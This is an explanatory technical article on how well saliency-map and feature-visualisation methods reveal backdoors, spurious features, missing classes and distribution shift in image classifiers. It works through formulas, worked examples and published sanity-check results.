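# How well saliency maps and feature visualisations reveal backdoors, spurious features and distribution shift

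## The defects, the methods and what an audit asks of them

Saliency maps and feature visualisations are images computed from a trained neural network to show what it responds to. A saliency map, also called an attribution map, scores how much each part of a single input influences the model's output, and is usually displayed as a heat map over the image. A feature visualisation is a synthetic image optimised to strongly activate a chosen unit or layer. Researchers developed most of the common methods between 2013 and 2018 for convolutional image classifiers, which pass small learned filters across an image and output one score per class. Auditors have since used both kinds of image to look for defects that accuracy tests miss.

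Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe a case of this sort. An engineer receives a network that detects knee arthritis in X-rays. She does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images. If her test images come from the same hospital, they carry the same tags and the network passes her tests. It may then fail at a clinic that tags its images differently.

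A saliency map can show an auditor a problem that accuracy figures would not reveal. For example, she might compute a map for one X-ray and find the brightest patch on the tag instead of the joint. This requires that the X-ray contain the tag and that the map depend on what this particular network learned, which is not true of every method. She also has to recognise the bright patch as a sign of a fault rather than noise.

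Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on new images from both institutions and on images from Indiana. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random image with pneumonia scores higher than a random image without it, where 0.5 is chance. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the two training institutions and 0.815 on the Indiana images. The difference in pneumonia rates between the training institutions contributed a lot to the higher score. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH, so ranking the images by institution alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

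A separate network identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, and its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Zech and colleagues inferred that the pneumonia network used the same information, and they supported this by resampling the training data. When both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the pneumonia network scored about equally on images from those hospitals and from Indiana (0.739 and 0.732). When nearly all the cases were at Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. The token was not the only cue, since on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital, and a cue spread that widely is hard to locate on any map.

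### Four defects

The tag is a spurious feature, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Judging whether a connection is real takes knowledge of the subject, because the data alone don't show that the tag is irrelevant to arthritis.

Spurious features mostly get in by accident, but a backdoor, or trojan, is planted deliberately by someone with access to the training process. It makes the model give a chosen output whenever a trigger is present, such as a small patch, a style or an everyday object. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, trained six networks with backdoors on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Validation accuracy, the share of held-out images that a network classifies correctly, fell by at most one percentage point, while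 accuracy on images with the trigger was near zero.

A missing class is a category whose images were all left out of training. Denain and Steinhardt trained three such networks, one without backpacks, one without academic gowns and one without Welsh springer spaniels. They picked the spaniel because they expected its absence to be harder to notice among ImageNet's many dogs. Accuracy on the missing class dropped to zero, but overall accuracy hardly changed because each class is only about a thousandth of the data.

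Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sort bugs by whether they enter through the training data, the model's parameters or the input at test time. Shift belongs to the last group, so the network itself may have no defect and simply be used on data it wasn't trained for. In practice, shift and spurious features tend to occur together. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that their COVID-19 classifiers lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals, and took the drop as a sign that the networks relied on cues specific to the source. Developers often miss such drops because, as *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*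 (2024) notes, they tend to draw test images from the same population as the training images.

### Stark and subtle

Denain and Steinhardt divide defects by whether ordinary validation data reveals them. A stark defect lowers accuracy on that data. Their examples are networks trained on noisy images, on images altered to cause misclassification, and on restyled images that make a network more sensitive to shape and less to texture. The networks trained on noisy images classified at most 40% of the validation images correctly, and the one trained on restyled images about 60%, so accuracy is enough to show that something is wrong without a saliency map.

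A subtle defect leaves validation accuracy almost unchanged and shows only on particular or unusual inputs. Backdoors, missing classes and most spurious features are subtle defects. Blurring faces in the training photographs caused another in one network, which lost less than one percentage point of accuracy overall but did badly on harmonicas because the blur hides the instrument.

The distinction is less firm than the two terms suggest. When Denain and Steinhardt printed the class number on every training image, the network did much worse on ordinary validation images, which have no numbers. They still list it with the subtle defects, alongside networks for which they marked only 10% to 50% of the images. The same network would presumably have scored very well on validation images that did carry the numbers.

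Whether a defect is subtle depends on the validation set as well as the model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, partly by using the word "Posting". The word occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts had the same headers, so relying on the word raised the test accuracy. Auditors use saliency maps and feature visualisations mainly to find subtle defects, but these methods have done much better on obvious ones.

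### Detection, localisation and discovery

Detection means recognising that a model is defective. The engineer with the knee X-rays could check whether her network's maps differ from those of a reference model (a normally trained model of the same kind) more than the maps of two normal models differ from each other. Researchers often measure the visual similarity of two maps with SSIM, which is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high.

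Localisation means telling which inputs, or which part of an input, the defect affects. A heat map that peaks on the tag shows which part of an image is affected. If the suspect network's maps differ from the reference model's only on tagged X-rays, the difference identifies the affected inputs.

Discovery means working out what the cue or trigger is without having been told. The engineer needs discovery because she doesn't know about the tag, and it is the most demanding task for the auditor. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the others. An auditor can establish that a model is abnormal without knowing why, or can locate a trigger precisely but only because someone else supplied an image containing it.

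### Maps from gradients

The plain gradient map comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Write $S_c(x)$ for the score that the network gives class $c$ on image $x$. The recipe is to run the image through the network, pick a class, and run one backward pass to get the derivative of its score with respect to every pixel:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

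For a colour image, each pixel's brightness in the map is the largest absolute gradient across its colour channels. A tiny change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot. The map therefore measures sensitivity, which differs from contribution, as the worked example below shows.

Raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that the derivative fluctuates sharply between images that no human could tell apart, so its value at any single point means little. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image $n$ times and average the maps:

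$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2)$$

Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and using more than about 50 samples hardly changed the map. The evaluation was visual because there was no ground truth. Tidier maps are easier to read, but their tidiness isn't evidence that they are correct.

Averaging over nearby images does little about saturation. A feature can have a large effect on the score and a derivative of zero at the input, because the score has already levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with this by adding up gradients along a path. Choose a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, usually a black image. Move from the baseline to the real image in a straight line, average the gradient along the way,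 and multiply by how far each pixel has moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

These values, called integrated gradients, satisfy completeness, which means that they sum over all pixels to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, the change in output between the baseline $x'$ and the image $x$. Software approximates the integral with a sum over small steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of it.

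### A worked example

Suppose a network has only two inputs, the brightness of a tag, $x_1$, and of a joint, $x_2$, and computes the score

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, 1) + \tfrac12 x_2^2$$

The tag raises the score until its brightness reaches 1, after which more brightness has no effect. The score rises from 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$ to $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$ at the image $(2, 1)$.

At $(2, 1)$ the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 0, since the tag is past its ceiling of 1, and the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $x_2 = 1$. The gradient map is therefore dark on the tag and bright on the joint, even though deleting the tag would cut the score from 1.5 to 0.5 and deleting the joint would cut it only to 1.0. SmoothGrad barely helps, because if brightness runs from 0 to 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, a fifth of that range, fewer than one sample in a hundred takes the tag below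 its ceiling.

For integrated gradients, the path is $(2\alpha, \alpha)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 1 while $2\alpha < 1$ and 0 afterwards, so its average is one half. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $\alpha$, which also averages one half:

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2 \times \tfrac12 = 1, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 1 \times \tfrac12 = 0.5$$

The two attributions add up to 1.5, as completeness requires, and the tag now gets two thirds of the credit. A sum over 5 steps would give 0.8 and 0.6, a total of 1.4, and 25 steps would give 0.96 and 0.52, a total of 1.48. An auditor can run this check on a real network and add steps if the total falls short.

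Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients attribute the whole change to $x_1$. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over every order, attributes half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. They argue that the straight line used by integrated gradients is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. However, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it offers corrected claims. Researchers are still studying the choice of path. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to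 Explain Deep Networks* (2025), for example, keeps the baseline and completeness but looks for an alternative to the straight line.

The baseline also matters for audits because a black one makes the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ zero for every black pixel. A solid black trigger therefore gets no attribution, even if the network relies on it. Any method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel values has the same problem when black is coded as 0. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a map made this way can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

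### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Most convolutional networks contain ReLU units, which pass a positive number on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Call the number that entered a unit on the forward pass $z$, and the signal that comes back to it from the layer above $R$. The ordinary gradient blocks $R$ wherever $z$ was negative. An earlier method, the deconvolutional network or DeconvNet, blocks $R$ wherever $R$ itself is negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two rules, so that a signal gets through only if both numbers are positive:

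| Method | Signal passed back | $z=2,\ R=4$ | $z=2,\ R=-3$ | $z=-1,\ R=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $R$ if $z>0$ | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| DeconvNet | $R$ if $R>0$ | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Guided backpropagation | $R$ if $z>0$ and $R>0$ | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The map that guided backpropagation produces is no longer the gradient of any function, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge, but it is crisp, and features such as eyes and fur stand out. This crispness can mislead. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found that the maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical on a photograph containing both animals.

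Grad-CAM gives up detail to get maps that do depend on the class. It works on the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids called feature maps, $A^k$, each recording where in the image some pattern occurred. First average the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ cells of each feature map, which gives that map a weight. Then add up the maps with those weights and set negative totals to zero:

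$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The last step of Grad-CAM keeps only evidence in favour of the class. The map has the same resolution as the layer it is computed from. In the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, this is 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-by-224 image. A small trigger may fill a single cell. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges this map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. The product has fine detail and depends on the class, but a pixel that scores zero in either map also scores zero in the product.

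### Maps from altered inputs

Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the network predicted "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it predicted "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball visible. The method requires a separate run of the network for every position, and Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM gives very similar maps with a small fraction of the computation.

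LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, hides many parts at once. It cuts the image into patches of similar pixels, called super-pixels, and makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out. Let $z'$ be the list of ones and zeros that records which patches remain, and $z$ the altered image. LIME runs the network $f$ on every copy and fits a simple linear model with weights $w$, in which copies close to the original count for more:

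$$\min_w \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w\cdot z'\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Here $D$ measures the distance from the original and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off with distance. The explanation is the set of patches with the largest positive weights, and a limit on the number of non-zero weights keeps it short.

Both methods work without access to the network's internals, so an auditor who cannot see inside it can still use them. Both also feed it images with grey holes, and a score may drop only because the training data had no such images. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this objection to altered images in general. LIME has another limitation, which Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. If a model calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no set of patches can explain the label, because the sepia tone covers the whole image. The traces of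 the hospital in the pneumonia X-rays were also partly spread across the image.

### Images made by optimisation

Feature visualisation turns the question round. Instead of asking which pixels of a given image matter, it asks what image would excite the network most. In the version of Simonyan and colleagues, known as activation maximisation, the network's weights stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts the pixels to solve

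$$\arg\max_{x}\; S_c(x) - \lambda \lVert x\rVert_2^2$$

The search starts from a blank image and follows the gradient to increase the class score, while a penalty term limits extreme pixel values. It maximises the raw score rather than the final probability because an optimiser can also raise the probability of one class by lowering the scores of all the others. The same procedure works for any unit inside the network.

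A caricature is a feature visualisation that starts from a real image. Let $f_\ell(x)$ be the list of activations that image $x$ produces at layer $\ell$. The caricature is the image whose own activations have the largest dot product with that list:

$$\arg\max_{x'}\; \langle f_\ell(x'),\, f_\ell(x)\rangle$$

The dot product grows when the new image excites the same units as the old one, and grows further when it excites them more strongly, so the optimiser exaggerates whatever the layer responded to in the old image. Denain and Steinhardt ran 512 steps of a regularised version of this search for each caricature.

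### Which methods need an input

| Method | What the auditor supplies | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation | An image and a class | A score for each pixel |
| Integrated gradients | An image, a class and a baseline | Pixel scores that add up to the change in output |
| Grad-CAM | An image, a class and a convolutional layer | A coarse heat map |
| Guided Grad-CAM | An image, a class and a convolutional layer | A detailed heat map |
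| Occlusion, LIME | An image, a class and a way to divide the image | A score for each region |
| Caricature | An image and a layer | A synthetic image |
| Activation maximisation | A class or unit, and no image | A synthetic image |

Every method here except activation maximisation needs an input image, which limits what an auditor can find. A saliency map scores only the pixels in that image. If the engineer has only untagged X-rays, no map can highlight the tag. At best, the model's reliance on the tag will have changed the maps of untagged images too. The same limit applies to a backdoor when nobody has a sample of the trigger. For a missing class, she would need an image from that class, and even then the map would only show which pixels supported the wrong answer.

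Caricatures depend on an input image, though they are easy to misplace in this scheme because they look as if the network generated them without one. A caricature exaggerates the activations an image produces, so if the image has no trigger, the activations contain no trace of one. Activation maximisation could in principle draw a trigger that the auditor has never seen, but the auditor would have to choose which of the 1,000 class scores, or the many more units inside the network, to visualise, and then recognise the trigger in a strange synthetic image.

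## Checking that a method responds to the model at all

A backdoor or a reliance on a hospital tag lies in a network's weights. If a method draws nearly the same map whatever the weights are, an auditor cannot use it to tell a network with such a defect from one without it. So it makes sense to check first whether the method responds to the model. The auditor can do this without knowing anything about the defect, by damaging a copy of the network and seeing whether the maps change.

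### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps from trained networks before and after replacing the learned weights with random ones. In the main test, they randomised the layers cumulatively, from the output towards the input. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in the others. Their largest network was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which they randomised in 17 steps. The others were small networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

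The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights did. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that part of this failure came from a bug in the 2018 code, which kept both kinds of map identical for the early layers. In the 2019 paper's own runs, guided backpropagation maps were still identical after the last layer was randomised, so the failure is real but narrower than the 2018 paper reported.

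Integrated gradients maps for a photograph of a junco still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of the network had been randomised, but the signs of the pixel values were scrambled. Adebayo and colleagues ranked the pixels by value and correlated the rankings from before and after randomisation. The correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, although the maps still looked related when the signs were ignored.

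The object's outline remains because, with a black baseline, integrated gradients give a black background a score of zero and a bright object a nonzero score, even if the gradient is pure noise. Two unrelated networks will therefore both appear to detect the object. An auditor who displays only absolute values, as many tools do, discards the signs, which are the part of the map that changed when the network was damaged.

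In a companion test, the researchers shuffled all the training labels instead of altering the weights. They trained each network until it had memorised more than 95% of the training images, but it did no better than chance on new ones. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed a lot, and Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected pieces. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

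In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues repeated the weight test with more methods, this time to imitate a real accident in which faulty code resets some weights before the network is used. They re-initialised the weights of a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet, starting from the top layer and working down. Maps from guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, PatternNet, PatternAttribution, deep Taylor decomposition and one preset of layer-wise relevance propagation barely changed while the higher layers were being reset. An auditor would have noticed this damage anyway from the wrong predictions, as most people in the paper's user study did.

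### Why some maps ignore the later layers

The methods that failed all replace the ordinary gradient with a rule of their own for passing a signal back through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, treats the class score as a quantity to share out. Each unit divides its share among the units below it according to how much they contributed. One common version, the $z^+$ rule, counts only positive contributions. If unit $i$ has activation $h_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ij}$ to unit $j$ above it, it receives

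$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{[w_{ij}h_i]^+}{\sum_k [w_{kj}h_k]^+}\, r_j$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]^+$ turns negative numbers into zero. Deep Taylor decomposition uses the same rule for every layer that follows a ReLU.

Passing relevance down through one layer amounts to multiplying it by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which has the form $C = c\gamma^{\top}$. For any vector $v$ that comes down from the top,

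$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^{\top}v) = \lambda c$$

The result always points in the direction $c$, and $v$ affects only its length $\lambda$. Software rescales a map before displaying it, which removes any difference in length, so the displayed map does not depend on the last layers.

A small example shows how fast this happens. Suppose every layer has two units and passes relevance down through the matrix

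$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1/3 \\ 1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

If all the relevance starts on the first unit, $(1, 0)$, for the class "cat" and on the second, $(0, 1)$, for "dog", the two vectors after one layer are $(0.67, 0.33)$ and $(0.33, 0.67)$. After five layers they are about $(0.502, 0.498)$ and $(0.498, 0.502)$, so the maps for cat and dog are practically the same.

Real networks behave much like this. Sixt and colleagues fed pairs of random vectors into the backward pass and measured the angle between them as they moved towards the input. For nearly all the modified rules they tested, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. They also compared the maps for an image's true class and a randomly chosen class, using 200 validation images per network. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and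 0.8 for the others. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which try to separate signal from noise in each unit's input, also converged, although the evidence for PatternAttribution is mainly empirical.

DeepLIFT was the only modified rule that passed. It compares each activation with its value on a reference input, and lets positive and negative relevance affect each other as they pass back through the network. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. The simplest LRP rule, which keeps negative contributions, also avoids this convergence, but in ordinary ReLU networks it is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input, so it tends to preserve the image's outline.

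Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason, since the extra ReLU in its backward pass makes it more than a chain of matrix products. Consider a network with one layer of hidden units and random weights. A unit is active only if its weight vector has a positive dot product with the image $x$. Guided backpropagation drops the active units that receive a negative signal from the layer above, then adds up positive multiples of the remaining weight vectors to form the map. With many units, the components perpendicular to $x$ cancel, leaving roughly a copy of $x$. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, prove this for a wide family of random weights and extend the argument to LRP and deep Taylor decomposition. They suggest reading such maps as the part of the input that the network used, instead of as scores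 for each pixel. This would explain why the maps look sensible but hardly change when the weights are randomised. However, their theorem covers only a random network with one hidden layer, and the evidence for deep trained networks is experimental.

| Method | When the later layers become random | What an auditor should watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | Map changes | Noise alone can make two maps differ |
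| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Coarse resolution |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Signs change, outline of the image remains | Absolute values hide the change |
| DeepLIFT | Map changes | Needs a reference input |
| Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet | Almost no change | Map can resemble the input |
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution, LRP with the $z^+$ rule | Almost no change | Map barely depends on the class |

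Sixt and colleagues also consider why so few users had noticed the problem. ImageNet photographs mostly contain one kind of object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. When a map does look wrong, users can easily blame the network instead of the method. Auditors can test for this with an image that contains two classes. If the maps for the two classes look alike, the method is probably ignoring the network's last layers.

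### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the 2018 result depends on the choice of images. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object. A random network may respond to it because there is nothing else to respond to, while a trained network should respond to it because it determines the correct label. The two saliency maps then agree, but their agreement is weak evidence about the method.

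To separate the two explanations, they designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random network. In one, each image showed a digit, either alone or beside a rectangle or an empty circle. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape, if any, and both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. For the trained networks, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant object, and their maps differed visibly from those for a random network.

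The evidence is limited to example maps, without similarity scores over a large set of images, but it does show that guided backpropagation can respond to training. This is consistent with Sixt and colleagues' finding, because a fully random network differs from a trained one in every layer, including the early layers to which guided backpropagation responds. An auditor still cannot rely on the method to reveal a fault confined to the last few layers.

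Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way researchers score the test. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of independent random noise have a covariance of about zero, so their SSIM is close to zero, which the test counts as a near-perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are statistically similar to noise. A noisy gradient method can therefore score well partly because its maps would differ anyway.

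Binder and colleagues also object that randomising from the top layer down leaves much of the network's behaviour intact, so a map that hardly changes may be accurate. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the whole network can't either, and a correct map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If two equally large groups of channels feed a unit through random weights, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other, their theorem gives the weaker group at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. The effect is stronger in networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When they randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original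 ones.

They also found that the methods that fail the randomisation test do better on a different kind of test. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they blurred the 30 patches that scored highest in each map and measured how far the prediction fell. It fell substantially more with guided backpropagation and several LRP variants than with the plain gradient or integrated gradients.

However, tests that remove parts of the input are also flawed, because damaging the input can itself lower the network's score. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a network that detects security holes in program code. Deleting the 20% of words that the plain gradient or integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the network's score by about 72%, while deleting 20% at random lowered it by 88%. A random choice cannot be the best explanation, so the drop must come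 largely from the damage.

He and colleagues propose changing the model gradually instead. They train a backdoor into a clean network and save copies along the way. For each copy, they record the probability of the backdoor's chosen class on an image with the trigger, and the share of the trigger that falls within the map's top-scoring features. A good method should cover more of the trigger as the backdoor strengthens. In one illustrated run on a ResNet-18, the two quantities had a correlation of 0.979 for the plain gradient and 0.607 for LIME. This test is closer to what an auditor needs than total randomisation, because the map has to follow one defect as it develops. The tester must already have the trigger, so the test is a way to choose a method in advance.

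Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the original test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, and randomises the network from the bottom up. Gradient methods did worse with the noise averaged out, while guided backpropagation barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on a VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet-18, so noise explains some of the original gap but not most of it.

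The other version replaces SSIM with the entropy of a map's values, roughly how widely they are spread, and checks whether this rises when the entire network is randomised. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods on this test, the reverse of the 2018 order. But no method was best on every network and dataset, and in some settings Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below a map of random numbers. Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the tests themselves on a scale from 0 to 1, and the original and both repaired versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74.

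The critics agree that a map should depend on the model. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check but reject it as a way of ranking methods that pass. Whether a method passes also depends on how much of the network is randomised. Every method that Hedström and colleagues tested changed at least somewhat under randomisation, but the modified backward rules fail when only the later layers change. Zheng and colleagues accept that this insensitivity is real, and their 2025 theory tries to explain it. For an audit, it is sensible to run the check on the network in question, reset the last layers separately from the rest, keep the signs of the map, and confirm that the predictions changed.

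### Wrong labels in the training data

Resetting a layer is a drastic change, so a method that responds to it may still miss a smaller fault. In their 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues tested this by flipping the labels of 10% of the images used to train a network to tell birds from dogs. They then computed two maps of a mislabelled image, one from this network and one from a network trained on the same image with its correct label.

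The SSIM between the two maps ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across the methods tested, and the researchers also judged the maps visually similar. These methods included the plain gradient, which had passed the randomisation test. In another of the paper's experiments, maps from the same methods did respond to a planted background. Accuracy was more informative here, since the network trained on the flipped labels scored 88% on test images, compared with 94% for the normal one.

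One reason may be that a bird remains the most distinctive thing in its photograph whichever label the network has learned for it. Both networks could use the same pixels to predict different labels, and a map highlighting those pixels would then be correct for both. This also fits the contrast with the 2018 experiment, in which the researchers shuffled every label and the gradient maps did change. An auditor who suspects labelling errors is unlikely to find them by looking through maps of the training images.

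### Whether feature visualisations take the same path as photographs

Feature visualisations depend on the weights because the optimiser that produces them follows the network's gradients. They can still mislead if the synthetic image activates a unit through a path that real images never use. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) develops a check for this.

The researchers visualised the units in the last layer of Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, where each unit stands for one known class. They then fed the visualisations back through the network and compared the activations in every layer with those produced by photographs. If the visualisation for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units as a photograph of a cat. They measured similarity by rank correlation, rescaled so that 1 is typical of two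 photographs of the same class and 0 is typical of photographs of different classes.

The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, a cat visualisation resembled photographs of cats about as little as photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas do. The similarity rose in the last third, where the visualisation has to activate the unit it was optimised for. Other measures of similarity showed the same pattern.

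Low similarity in the earliest layers would be unsurprising because synthetic images have unusual colours and textures. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but point out that the mismatch extends into middle layers that earlier research had associated with parts of objects. The experiment covers one network and one standard way of making the images, so it does not show how well newer visualisation methods would work. The researchers recommend using feature visualisations to generate ideas rather than to confirm them, and always alongside real images. They also showed that a model's builder can make its feature visualisations misleading while leaving its behaviour on ordinary images almost unchanged, so an outside auditor should not rely on the visualisations alone.

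### What the theorems rule out

In the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues ask whether a better optimiser could solve the problem. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that turns an image into an activation between 0 and 1. They then suppose that the visualisation is perfect, so that the user receives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both activation values, and ask how well she can predict $f(x)$ for a new image $x$.

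She can always guess the midpoint between the highest and lowest values, and she will never be wrong by more than half the range:

$$|f(x) - \text{guess}| \le \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

By the theorem, someone reading a function's visualisations cannot guarantee an error below half the range. Whatever rule she uses to read them, some other function of the same type has exactly the same visualisations and makes her error at least that large. This holds for arbitrary functions, for neural networks, and even for functions that she knows to be piecewise linear or to rise steadily with each input.

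A version of the knee X-ray example makes the problem concrete. Let $x_1$ be the brightness of the tag and $x_2$ that of the joint, both between 0 and 1, and compare two units:

$$f = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2, \qquad g = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$$

Units $f$ and $g$ both reach their maximum of 1 when the tag and joint are fully bright and their minimum of 0 when both are dark, so their visualisations are identical. On an image with a bright tag and a dark joint, however, $f$ gives 0.9 and $g$ gives 0.1. The visualisations can't show that $f$ relies mostly on the tag and $g$ mostly on the joint.

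These two functions are about as simple as functions of two inputs can be. Geirhos and colleagues find a guarantee only for functions that are constant or straight lines in a single input. If the user knows a small limit on how quickly the activation can change, she can at least tell whether a new image's activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

The theorem concerns guarantees over all inputs, but an auditor may need much less. If a trigger dominates the image that most strongly activates a class's unit, she might recognise it without being able to predict anything else about the unit. However, an ordinary-looking visualisation does not prove that the unit behaves well on other images.

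Saliency maps face a similar limit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) shows that methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour, including whether it relies on a spurious feature. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline, as in the earlier worked example. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, its attributions are the sum of the attributions for those functions. The theorems also assume a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition that most neural networks satisfy.

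In the earlier example, the tag's contribution at a brightness of 2 was $\min(x_1, 1) = 1$. Replacing that term with $\tfrac12 x_1$ or $\tfrac12(5x_1 - 2x_1^2)$ gives two other networks. Both new terms are also 0 at the baseline and 1 at brightness 2, so integrated gradients give the tag an attribution of 1 in all three networks. But if the tag gets slightly brighter, its contribution stays level in the original network, rises in the second and falls in the third. The attribution doesn't show this difference because it depends only on the term's values at the baseline and at the image.

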